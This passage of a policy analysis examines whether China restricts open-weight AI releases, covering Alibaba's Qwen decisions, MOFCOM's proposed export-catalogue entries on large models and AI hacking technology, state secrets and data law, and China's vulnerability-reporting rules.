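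Alibaba's open release of Qwen3.8-Max in August was therefore the exception. The company previewed the model within days of Kimi K3's debut and released the weights sixteen days after K3's. According to Qwen's model card, it is the first Max-class model to get an open release. Yicai Global attributes the change to the success of other Chinese companies, which had won market share with cheap open models.

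Even then, Alibaba kept some features for its hosted version. The downloadable version handles only text and can't answer without first reasoning step by step. The hosted version also accepts images, has built-in tools and by default can take in about four times as much text at once. Paying customers want these features, and leaving them out of the downloadable version has no obvious connection to security.

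The open period lasted one generation. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max through its cloud at $1.50 per million input tokens, half of what hosts charged for K3 at launch. The model also seems cheaper to run than its predecessor. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it uses 71 billion parameters at a time, compared with 95 billion for Qwen3.8-Max. A model that is cheaper to run leaves its owner a better margin, and would have appealed to rival hosts for the same reason if the weights had been published. At the launch Alibaba promised to open smaller versions (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026), and the first came out within three weeks (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

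### Telling a business decision from a security decision

Commercial value and hacking ability both tend to rise as models improve. A company that cared only about money might therefore close its most dangerous models simply because they were its most valuable ones. An observer who saw only which models stayed closed could easily conclude that somebody was worried about security. Other evidence separates the motives better:

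| Evidence | Suggests business | Suggests security |
|---|---|---|
| Who can buy hosted access | Anyone who pays, including foreigners | Vetted or domestic users |
| What the public version lacks | Features that customers pay for | Hacking ability in particular |
| Which companies stop publishing | Those with their own clouds | Those with the best hacking models, even if they are short of chips |
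| When the weights come out | After a rival publishes, or a newer model replaces this one | After new safeguards or software repairs |

None of these is decisive alone. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, so a company that openly sells a hosted model may still worry about hacking.

Most of the evidence suggests that Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max for business reasons. Developers can buy access to the model through an ordinary API, Alibaba owns a cloud business, and it also withheld the weights of earlier flagships. The model also doesn't look like the most dangerous one in China. It scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding challenges, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, yet Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro that same month. A coding test is an imperfect measure of hacking ability, but an official worried about attacks would have had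 more reason to stop Moonshot from publishing.

Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba says it removed training data that would improve attack skills and kept data on finding and repairing flaws, so it had thought about misuse. This is weak evidence about its decision on the weights, though, because removing the attack data would have made the model safer to publish. The timing is stronger evidence. Qwen4-Max was Alibaba's first flagship after Announcement No. 48, and the prospect of registering an export may have tipped a close decision.

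A start-up's decision to keep a strong model closed would be harder to explain financially, because the start-up would give up the use of other companies' chips and a share of those companies' revenue. MiniMax's decision to offer some of M4's abilities only to selected Chinese institutions is closer to this case than anything Alibaba has done.

### Late models

US policy is making it harder for Chinese labs to finish the models they might later withhold. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Such data centres outside China had let Chinese labs use Nvidia chips without importing them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed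 sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

The rule should make releases rarer, but it gives labs no new reason to keep a finished model closed. If anything, a lab with fewer chips needs outside hosts more. An American company running Kimi for its own customers is presumably not supplying computing power to Moonshot, so the rule may still allow this kind of hosting.

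Measures against distillation could add to the delay. The White House has accused Moonshot of stealing technology from Anthropic, which Chinese officials deny. If American companies get better at stopping rivals from collecting their models' answers, Chinese labs will have to produce more training data themselves, which also takes computing power. Hacking ability might be affected less, since distillation probably contributed little to it.

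Outsiders can most easily recognise a withheld model when its maker has already announced it, as Z.ai had when it held back GLM-5.3 for about a month. If a company announces nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has a finished model.

Moonshot's estimate implies that its major releases now come about six months apart. Counting from K3's debut in July 2026, the next would be due around January 2027, or in July 2027 or later if the company loses its overseas chips. If K3.1 Pro counts as a major release, both dates would be about three months later. The lack of a major Moonshot release in the spring of 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that Beijing had stopped a model, because the chip rule could also cause the delay.

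## China's export controls on AI models and hacking tools

Export law gives Chinese officials a direct say in whether companies can publish the weights of their AI models. Publishing weights lets people abroad download technology developed in China, and Chinese law can treat that as an export. The controlled technologies are listed in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the export catalogue), which China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry have revised several times since 2001. In October 2026, the two ministries proposed adding the largest AI models and two kinds of hacking technology.

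### How the catalogue works

The catalogue has two lists. Companies may not export technology on the prohibited list, and they need a licence from MOFCOM to export technology on the restricted list. They can export other technology freely, but must register the contract.

Under China's technology export regulations, a company must apply twice to get an ordinary licence. It first applies for permission to negotiate, and the two ministries have 30 working days to decide. If they agree, the company may hold substantive talks with the foreign buyer and sign a contract. It then submits the contract to MOFCOM, which has another 15 working days to issue the licence. Government review can therefore take nine weeks. The procedure is written for exports with a buyer and a contract, and a company that posts weights on a public website has neither.

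Each technology in the catalogue has a code of six digits and a letter. According to the July 2025 edition, which CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated into English, the first two digits give the year of the announcement, the next two the industry and the last two the place in the sequence, while the letter marks the technology as prohibited (J) or restricted (X). The ministries gave the largest AI models the code 266504X, which means they proposed the entry in 2026 and want to restrict the models' export rather than ban it. The accepted reasons for restricting a technology include protecting health and the environment, keeping to treaties, and a catch-all for other cases that laws or regulations call for, so the ministries have wide discretion to add entries.

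The ministries had already used the catalogue to gain a say over an AI system in August 2020. After President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business, they restricted the export of technology that analyses data to recommend content to individual users, as TikTok's feed does. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to hand over the most valuable part of what it was selling. The revision was broad, and the official list of changes, *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》调整内容* (2020), also includes an adjusted entry on silkworms and the removal of a ban on exporting a method of making caffeine.

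BestHub's *Will TikTok's Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?* reports that Chinese experts advised ByteDance at the time to consider pausing substantive negotiations until it had completed the legal procedures. They reasoned that ByteDance's engineers in China kept supplying the algorithm to its foreign businesses, so a sale might mean sending code or usage rights abroad. ByteDance promised to comply with the law. The sale didn't go through, partly because of the catalogue and partly because of American court rulings and a change of president.

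The TikTok case does show that Beijing doesn't need an outright ban. A restriction was enough to give it a veto, and the ministries could write one quickly, while a deal was under discussion, to fit a particular company without naming it. An open release gives them less time, because a company can upload a model's weights in an afternoon, while TikTok's buyers needed months of negotiation.

In the next revision, in December 2023, the ministries cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, according to *因时而变* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun. They had published a draft in late 2022, and after hearing from industry they narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on advanced technology. Duan and colleagues considered the result good news for internet and AI companies that wanted to expand abroad.

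### The talks of June and July 2026

Chinese officials began discussing limits on AI models with companies in June 2026, the same month the US Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks led by MOFCOM and joined by China's state planning agency. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

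Reuters first reported on 7 July that Chinese officials were considering export controls on AI models. According to a summary in RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), the officials were considering restrictions or licences that might apply to both closed and open models. They also discussed making it an offence under the 2015 National Security Law to steal or leak a company's model technology, and limiting the funding of AI start-ups. Two weeks later, Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the consultations were continuing and included chip companies.

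In this period, Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but it advised businesses to stop assuming that every future Chinese model would be released worldwide, immediately and with downloadable weights. It also advised businesses that depended on a Chinese model to have a second supplier ready.

The proposal that came out of the talks in October was much milder than the harshest option. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministries had listened fully to the main companies' opinions, but did not list their objections. The exemptions left room for the three companies' businesses. Alibaba sells cloud services abroad, ByteDance reaches foreigners mainly through apps, and Z.ai publishes weights. The companies may have got much of what they asked for, or the ministries may never have seriously meant to stop such business.

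### What the ministries proposed to control

The two ministries published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposes 40 additions to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of these technologies and restrict the export of the other 26. The public had until 15 November to comment.

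Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the annex that lists the technologies. The ministries would restrict a large model if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its ability is "globally leading", which the annex defines as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

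Under separate rules on training data, the ministries would ban the export of models that companies train on China's "core data" and then offer as a service. Core data, the most sensitive class under the 2021 Data Security Law, covers national security, the foundations of the economy and similarly vital matters. A model trained on "important data", the next class down, would be restricted whatever its size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

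Most commercial models learn largely from public text and code, so these rules may apply to few of them. The rules could apply to a hacking model if a company trained it on unpublished flaws in Chinese government systems, since officials could plausibly classify a list of such flaws as core or important data.

The AI entries also cover agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to Token Runner, the thresholds are breaking a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60 agents at once and using at least 200 tools. The ministries would ban the export of agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Other entries cover chip design and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

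Two of the additions are about hacking. MOFCOM named both in a question-and-answer statement, which the news site ifeng carried as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | Restricted |

"Mutation" presumably refers to malware that keeps rewriting itself so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. The ministry's spokesperson explained the ban by saying that such technology could help someone attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems, and would endanger China and everyone else if criminals or other non-state groups got hold of it. People in Washington and London make a similar argument about open-weight models, but MOFCOM applied it to a technology and did not mention open-weight models in that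 passage.

### Which test would catch a model like Kimi K3

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, shows how differently the three tests work. Most very large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text they process. Training cost depends on that active fraction, and a standard estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × (active parameters) × (training tokens)

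The 6 arises because each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the parameters afterwards. Suppose that the model has 50 billion active parameters and that its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. Both numbers are assumptions, chosen as plausible for a model of this kind:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

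This estimate is 9% of the 10^26 threshold. To reach it, Moonshot would need to train such a model on about 333 trillion tokens, or train one with about 556 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The estimate leaves out later training, such as practice on coding problems, but doubling it to include that gives 1.8 × 10^25, still less than a fifth of the threshold. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, so the estimate for training it on 30 trillion tokens is 1.7 × 10^25.

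The parameter test covers the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the 2 trillion threshold. It would also cover models the size of Qwen3.8-Max, at 2.4 trillion, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at about 3 trillion. The compute test looks like a precaution for later models, at least while Chinese companies are short of chips.

A company could avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, and some strong models, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, are already below the limit. The top-ten test would still apply, and a company could avoid it only by making a worse model or by waiting. A model that ranks eighth in March may rank fifteenth in July, and if it met neither of the other tests, its maker could then export it without a licence, so the rules would give companies a reason to delay. The ministries also left room for argument about which evaluations are "mainstream",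 which matters because a model can do very well on one ranking and badly on another.

None of the three thresholds is based on hacking ability. Kimi K3 would need a licence even though it never completed an exploit in the British and American tests. A much smaller model trained specifically to break into computers could fall below all three. The catalogue could restrict that model's export only through its entries on hacking.

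### The routes the draft leaves open

MOFCOM made some ways of taking a model abroad easier than others. The following table combines the notice with the spokesperson's answers.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment once the catalogue is final |
|---|---|
| Offers it to foreigners through an API, app or website | Outside the rules for models |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the rules for models |
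| Publishes the weights | Automatic licensing |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licensing possible |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Exports technology that is already public | Outside the rules |

Under automatic licensing, the authorities grant a permit when a company files the paperwork, normally without reviewing each case. The spokesperson described the result as 即报即出, roughly "file and export at once", and said that this would "basically" be achieved. The word "basically" leaves room for exceptions, as does the phrase "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", which doesn't specify which measure would apply to whom.

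Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, place this provision under the aim of encouraging open source. The same treatment would apply to building computing centres abroad, having chips made abroad, doing joint research that uses foreign resources and working on international standards. So the ministries have marked open-weight release as one of several welcome activities. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains Beijing's general preference for openness by saying that China can't match American hardware, so it releases models and lets developers around the world improve them. This may also be why the ministries welcome open-weight release.

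In practice, the two provisions encourage companies to publish model weights, because publishing them for everybody is easier than installing them on one foreign customer's servers. Once a company has published a model, the technology is public, and later deliveries to foreign customers fall outside the rules. The ordinary licence procedure most affects companies that want to keep a model closed and still sell copies to foreign banks or governments.

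MOFCOM would let foreigners use a restricted Chinese model on its maker's servers without a licence, the reverse of the American order of June. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as an effort to limit transfers of technology that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its rivalry with Washington. Allowing hosted access fits that aim, because a foreign competitor learns much less from it than from a copy of the weights. But a foreign hacker can still do harm with hosted access, so if misuse had been the main concern, hosted access to the strongest models would have been an obvious thing to regulate.

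MOFCOM promised automatic licensing for 开源 ("open-sourcing"), but the spokesperson did not say whether weights under a restrictive licence qualify. The licences that Moonshot and Alibaba introduced in the summer set conditions for large hosting companies. Many programmers wouldn't call such licences open source, because an open-source licence normally lets anyone use the software for any business. It would be surprising if officials excluded the most famous Chinese open models on this ground, but companies would still want to check.

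### Registration

All of this was still a proposal in early December, except for a registration requirement that took effect the day the announcement was published. Until the new catalogue comes into force, a company must register on MOFCOM's website before it exports any of the listed technologies. The requirement covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and a change that puts its Chinese owner under foreign control. It also applies to exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. MOFCOM can order a company to register in other situations.

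The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the amount of money involved. These details suit a sale better than a public download, which anyone in any country could receive. The company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

Registration gives MOFCOM advance warning of a model's release. It isn't a licence, as Token Runner points out, and neither the notice nor the spokesperson's answers describe a way for MOFCOM to reject a registration. But an official who learns about a model before its weights are public has time to call the company, and that can be enough to stop the release because the Chinese state has many other powers over firms, including secrecy law and direct orders.

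Two companies had registered within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account connected with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to Stan. The next day MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, Token Runner reports. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment.

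The account's wording suggests that the two companies received permission, which the notice doesn't provide for. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) also describes an approval, but notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. The officials behind the account may only have wanted to reassure investors, or MOFCOM may already treat registration as a form of consent. The difference matters a lot for a dangerous model, because MOFCOM could refuse to register it if registration is a form of consent.

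The registrations are weak evidence about the models' hacking ability. No public account names the models concerned, and a company could register an ordinary model without anyone examining what it can do to a computer network. The registrations are better evidence that the paperwork is quick, since two companies completed it less than a week after the rule appeared.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and published its weights after the registration rule took effect. The model was over the draft's size limit and, by AISI's measurements, about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. If Moonshot followed the rule, MOFCOM knew about the release beforehand and apparently didn't object. That doesn't prove officials found the model's hacking ability acceptable, since they may not have assessed it.

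### Is a general model a hacking tool?

The most important uncertainty in the draft is whether the two new entries cover the weights of a general-purpose model that can also hack. Mythos Preview is such a model, and a Chinese equivalent probably would be too. Such a model can certainly help somebody write malicious code or find flaws, but its weights may not count as a "technology" for doing so under the entries.

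MOFCOM's spokesperson named the entries without defining them, and the answer decides what would happen to an open release:

| How officials read the entries | What a company could do with the weights |
|---|---|
| They cover only purpose-built hacking tools and methods | Publish, with automatic licensing if the model meets one of the three tests for large models |
| A general model also counts as vulnerability-discovery technology | Publish with a licence, which may or may not be automatic |
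| A general model also counts as malicious-code technology | Not publish |

The structure of the draft supports the narrow reading. The ministries restricted large models in a separate entry with its own thresholds. That entry would be pointless if the ban on malicious-code technology already covered every model able to write malware, because most good coding models can do so once someone removes their safeguards. The broad reading would forbid the export of nearly all of them, including models far weaker than Kimi K3. That would be hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's assurance that the vast majority of AI technology would remain free to export, and even harder to reconcile with the promise of automatic licensing for open source.

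The spokesperson also said that the controls don't cover products made with a listed technology. It is unclear how this applies to software. The draft lists large models themselves as technology, so an exporter probably couldn't avoid the controls on a model trained for hacking by arguing that the model is a product and only the method of training it is technology.

MOFCOM's reasoning supports the broad reading. The ministry wants to ban malicious-code technology because of what criminals and other non-state groups could do with it. They could do the same things with the weights of a general model that is very good at writing malware, whatever its developer intended. An official who took the rule's purpose seriously would therefore look at what the model can do. To avoid banning every coding model, the official could set a threshold, such as the ability to carry out a complete attack without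 help.

A small difference in wording may be a clue to such a threshold. The list of prohibited technologies refers to "AI-driven" malicious code. Ifeng's version of the spokesperson's explanation for the ban has "autonomously driven by AI", but Xie and Huang's report for Xinhua omits "autonomously". If the ministries are partly concerned with autonomy, a model that writes malware on request might be acceptable, while a system that produces and adapts it unsupervised would not. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one adverb that could simply be loose drafting.

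Neither entry's name clearly covers writing exploits, either. AI-assisted discovery covers only finding the flaw. Malicious code ordinarily means viruses and similar programs that do damage once they are running, whereas an exploit gives the attacker access and may contain nothing that a virus scanner would recognise. Penetration testers also write exploits as part of their job. An official could classify exploit-writing under either entry or neither, so the final text would need to be clearer if the ministries mean to control it.

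Automatic licensing almost certainly wouldn't cover a model that officials put under the prohibited entry, because prohibited technologies can't be licensed at all. The spokesperson's statement suggests that it would cover a model under the restricted entry. The spokesperson promised automatic licensing for the open-sourcing of "AI-type technology" and announced no exception for technology that finds vulnerabilities. Taken literally, this means a company could publish even a tool built specifically to find flaws, and the ministry would grant the permit on filing. Defenders also want such tools, which may be why the ministries restricted this technology instead of banning it.

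Officials seem unlikely to follow the literal reading in every case. They may add an exception to the final text, or keep the text and treat an alarming model as outside the ordinary course. Either step would make the permit for such a model discretionary instead of automatic.

A company could cite the exclusion for public technology to argue that the entry no longer covers AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Researchers have published many papers on using AI to find flaws, and anyone can download the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. MOFCOM could answer that each new model is a new technology and that only the published ones are exempt. MOFCOM's answer seems better, since otherwise one open release would permanently exempt every later model. But the company's argument gets stronger with every open release, because the next model adds less to what attackers can already download.

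The narrow reading of the ban is more likely, because the broad one would cause too much trouble for an industry that the ministries say they support. The odds are closer to even that officials would count a very capable general model as restricted vulnerability-discovery technology. Doing so would have little downside for them, since the largest models need a licence anyway, and it would let them cover smaller models that are unusually good at hacking.

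The spokesperson invited anyone having difficulty with registration to consult the ministries, so a lab that is unsure about a model can ask before publishing it. The lab can also remove the abilities most likely to cause trouble. MiniMax's restricted public version of M4 is consistent with such caution, though the draft may not have been the reason for it. The ministries' private answers to companies may matter more than the definitions, and outsiders are unlikely to see those answers.

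### After the comment period

The ministries stopped taking comments on 15 November. Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on MOFCOM's pages on 28 October, and there was still no sign of one in early December. Earlier revisions suggest this is normal. The ministries took about a year to finalise the draft of late 2022 and about six months to finalise the one they proposed in January 2025. The same range would put the new catalogue between April and October 2027, though the ministries could move sooner if a particular model alarmed them, as they did over TikTok.

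Commentators have mostly described the draft as an attempt to supervise exports without stopping them. Reuters wrote that the API exemption could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight. DIGITIMES expects companies to face "more clearly defined" restrictions (*China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026), which is true of the size limits but much less true of the entries on hacking.

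Chinese commentators put more weight on protecting technology from rivals. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan argues that the catalogue can prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work. In the same article, Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, says the draft prohibits "core" large models and restricts "important" ones. Zhao seems to be simplifying the rules about data, because the annex bans models because of the data that went into them and has no general ban on the most powerful models.

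These comments address the draft as a whole, and hardly any discuss general models that can hack. The 2023 revision gives some reason to expect companies' objections to make the entries narrower or more precise. Each entry in the catalogue has a line for "control points", the specific features that bring a technology under control, and the ministries could use that line to limit the two hacking entries to purpose-built tools. If they added a measure of what a model can do, such as completing an intrusion without human help, the catalogue would become the first Chinese export rule to tie the release of a general model directly to its hacking ability. Until then, a lab with such a model has to register it, but no published export rule clearly forbids the lab from uploading the weights.

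## State secrets, vulnerability rules and direct orders

Chinese officials could stop a release without export law by classifying the model as a state secret, using data or AI rules against its maker, or telling the company not to publish. They have never publicly done any of this to stop an open-weight release, but they have spent years keeping skilled hackers and newly found software flaws inside the country.

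| Power | Who decides | What triggers it | Known use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | Central, provincial and city authorities, or bodies they authorise | Disclosure could harm national security or interests | No public case of a classified model |
| Data Security Law | National security reviewers | Data processing that may affect national security | No public case involving weights |
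| Generative AI filing | Cyberspace Administration of China | Offering an AI service to the public in China | Hundreds of hosted services |
| Vulnerability rules | Mainly the industry ministry | Discovery of a software flaw | No public case involving a model |
| Investment review | A body led by the state planning agency and MOFCOM | A foreign takeover | The sale of Manus to Meta |
| Informal instruction | Any agency with influence over the company | Officials' own judgement | Hard for outsiders to detect |

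### Classifying a model as a state secret

The State Secrets Law covers matters whose disclosure could harm China's security or interests. The legislature revised it in February 2024 but kept the old list of categories, as NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows. One category is "Secret matters concerning science and technology" in HRIC's translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2010). The law sets three levels of secrecy, which normally last up to 10, 20 or 30 years.

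Information becomes a state secret only when an authorized body classifies it. Central and provincial authorities can classify at all three levels, and cities at the lower two. The police and state security agencies can also classify matters within their own work, which plausibly includes hacking tools. A company without the authority to classify that produces something secret must protect it and then ask the authorities to classify it.

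Under the 2015 rules on science and technology secrets, officials should classify a technology if its disclosure could weaken defence or policing, make Chinese science less competitive, hold back long-term development, or damage China's reputation and foreign relations. A model that can break into well-defended networks could easily meet the first test. The rules also include "parameters" among the details that may need protection. The term presumably refers to engineering settings, but a model's weights are also parameters.

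A private company would have a good argument against classifying its unpublished weights. They are usually a trade secret, and the secrecy bureau's 2025 classification rules bar officials from classifying trade secrets. Officials could reply that a model with serious hacking ability is more than a commercial matter. The state's own secrecy officials, in the national or provincial secrecy administration, would decide any dispute.

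The 2025 rules also forbid officials to classify anything that is already lawfully public or whose spread they can't control, so they would have to classify a model before it was uploaded. If a classified model leaked, a Chinese website hosting it would have to stop the transfer and report it, but a foreign site such as Hugging Face would have no such duty.

Officials are supposed to classify only what appears in government catalogues of secret matters, and those catalogues can also be secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one of them already covers AI models.

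A model built with secret material would be easier to classify as secret. If a security agency gave a lab its collection of unpublished flaws for training, the resulting model might reveal them, and the lab would probably have to treat it as secret. The lab could still publish a version trained without them. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* says that the 2024 revision mainly affects government agencies and businesses with access to state secrets, which would leave out a lab that does only commercial work.

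Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government uses special models for secret work. In ChinaTalk's July discussion, Irene Zhang describes October 2025 guidance telling agencies not to put secrets into models that aren't cleared to handle them, which implies that some models are cleared. But an agency can run an ordinary public model on a secure network, so the guidance doesn't show that anyone has classified a model's weights. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, because the authorities would have little reason to announce one.

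### Data law, cybersecurity law and the AI filing system

The Data Security Law defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which, read literally, includes model weights. It also lets the state review data processing that may affect national security, and the result is final. China Services Info's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* reports that the 2024 revision of the secrecy law was meant to connect the two laws. Under the 2025 classification rules, for example, data that are harmless separately can become secret when combined, and whoever combines them must protect and report the collection, even if no catalogue mentions it. This rule fits a large database of software flaws better than a model that has learned from public code.

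China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025), and the article took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text quoted by the news site Huanqiu, the state will support research, training data and computing power, and improve risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article doesn't limit what a model may do or require anyone to test one, though regulators could cite it if they later wrote such a rule.

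The filing rules for generative AI are more specific. Under measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six ministries issued in 2023, a company must register before it offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public. In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) counts 748 registered services by the end of 2025, plus 435 applications that went through a separate process because they use registered models. Each applicant submits a safety self-assessment of more than 100 pages covering its training data sources, content test results and emergency plans. The tests cover 31 risks in five categories. A company that skips registration can face fines, removal from app stores or suspension of its service.

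The filing system was built to control what a chatbot tells the Chinese public. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Aqib Zakaria says he doesn't think the regulators check for hacking or biological capabilities. Companies have to register because they offer a service, so one that only posted weights on a foreign website might not have to file. But the large labs also offer chatbots and APIs in China, so the CAC could threaten a lab's hosted service to stop it from publishing weights.

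No published Chinese rule appears to require a test of hacking ability before a company releases a model's weights. The secrecy rules require an assessment of the harm disclosure would do but don't specify how to measure it, and MOFCOM's new export registration doesn't require hacking scores either.

Officials may still find out informally. Zakaria thinks somebody at the lab would have to tell them that the new model was different, and they would have to believe it. Zhang replies that the CAC is probably in close contact with the labs and probably has some idea of what a model can do before release. After talking to researchers in China, Lily Ottinger came to think that labs short of computing power will make models only as safe as the law requires. If Ottinger is right, the missing test matters a great deal, because a lab that isn't required to measure hacking ability may not measure it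 carefully.

### The halt to foreign hacking contests

Until 2018, Chinese teams dominated Pwn2Own, a Vancouver contest that pays researchers for breaking into popular software, whose makers then fix the flaws. At the end of 2017, the Chinese government told Beijing Chaitin Technology, one of the leading teams, not to take part in such contests, according to a company representative cited in *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don’t help others*. Chinese teams were absent from Pwn2Own the following March. CyberScoop's *China’s government is keeping its security researchers from attending conferences* quotes the organiser as saying that "regulatory changes in some countries" no longer allowed participation.

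The written rule restricted competing abroad but did not ban it. The official notice, translated in New America's *New Red Tape for Chinese Cybersecurity Competitors (Translation)*, forbids contestants to give foreigners information about flaws that could endanger China's security or the public interest. People who work on major state or military security projects must also report to the police before they compete abroad. Under the notice alone, other researchers could apparently still take some of their work to Vancouver. The government went further in what it told Chaitin, which is a reason not to judge the state's control over AI releases from published rules alone.

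Pwn2Own contestants found fewer working exploits in 2018, and nobody tried to hack the Chrome browser. Tom's Hardware's *Pwn2Own 2018* (2018) attributes this partly to Chrome's strong defences and partly to the smaller number of researchers.

The head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 had called software flaws "important strategic resources" that should stay in China. MERICS's *Chinese hackers are expected to put their country first* suggests that the state might benefit because, if fewer skilled people examine Western software, more of its flaws stay open for Chinese hackers to use. But researchers could still report flaws directly to foreign companies at that time, so the halt closed only one route for getting flaws to people who could fix them.

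China also set up its own hacking contests, including the Tianfu Cup. A researcher quoted in Insurance Journal (2025) says leaked records from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, indicate that the Tianfu Cup was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for a government ministry. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) cites an MIT Technology Review report that China used a prize-winning iPhone hack against the Uyghurs.

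The state wanted to automate this work long before language models could do it. In 2017 it began backing contests for programs that find, exploit and patch flaws automatically. Cary's *Robot Hacking Games* traces this interest to a similar American contest in 2016 and points out that the technology would help both attackers and defenders. Mythos-level models now do much of what those contests were meant to achieve, so Chinese security agencies are unlikely to overlook their value.

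### The duty to report software flaws

In July 2021 three Chinese agencies issued rules that require companies to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days of learning about them. The rules took effect that September and still apply, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*. Researchers may not publish details of a flaw before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and MIIT, and they may not publish code that demonstrates how to exploit it. The security company Binary Defense notes that they also may not share unpublished details with foreigners other than the product's maker.

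China's foreign ministry told Insurance Journal that the rules are meant to prevent leaks and explicitly support giving information to product makers, including foreign ones. The text matches that description, but a foreign maker that does business in China then has to report the flaw to MIIT, possibly before it has a fix.

One way these rules could apply to a lab is through a ban on distributing programs that exploit flaws. The ban covers only tools made specially for harmful use, so it probably doesn't cover the weights of a general model, though it might cover a version trained only to break into computers.

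MIIT could also learn how good a model is, without testing it, from the flaws the model finds. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, read the duty to report as covering flaws in software that a company uses as well as in software it makes. If a Chinese lab used its model to search common software, as Anthropic and its partners did with Mythos Preview, it might have to send the ministry many reports. A lab that tested its model only on old, published flaws would have nothing new to report.

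Organisations that collect software flaws and refuse to correct a breach of the rules face fines of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), according to Han Kun. Officials can also punish companies in other ways. In 2021, an Alibaba researcher discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, software used in millions of systems, and reported it privately to the Apache volunteers who maintain it, as is normal practice. MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud from a security partnership for six months because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly. Scott and colleagues couldn't establish whether MIIT relied on the new rules or on a clause in the partnership contract.

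### What changed after 2021

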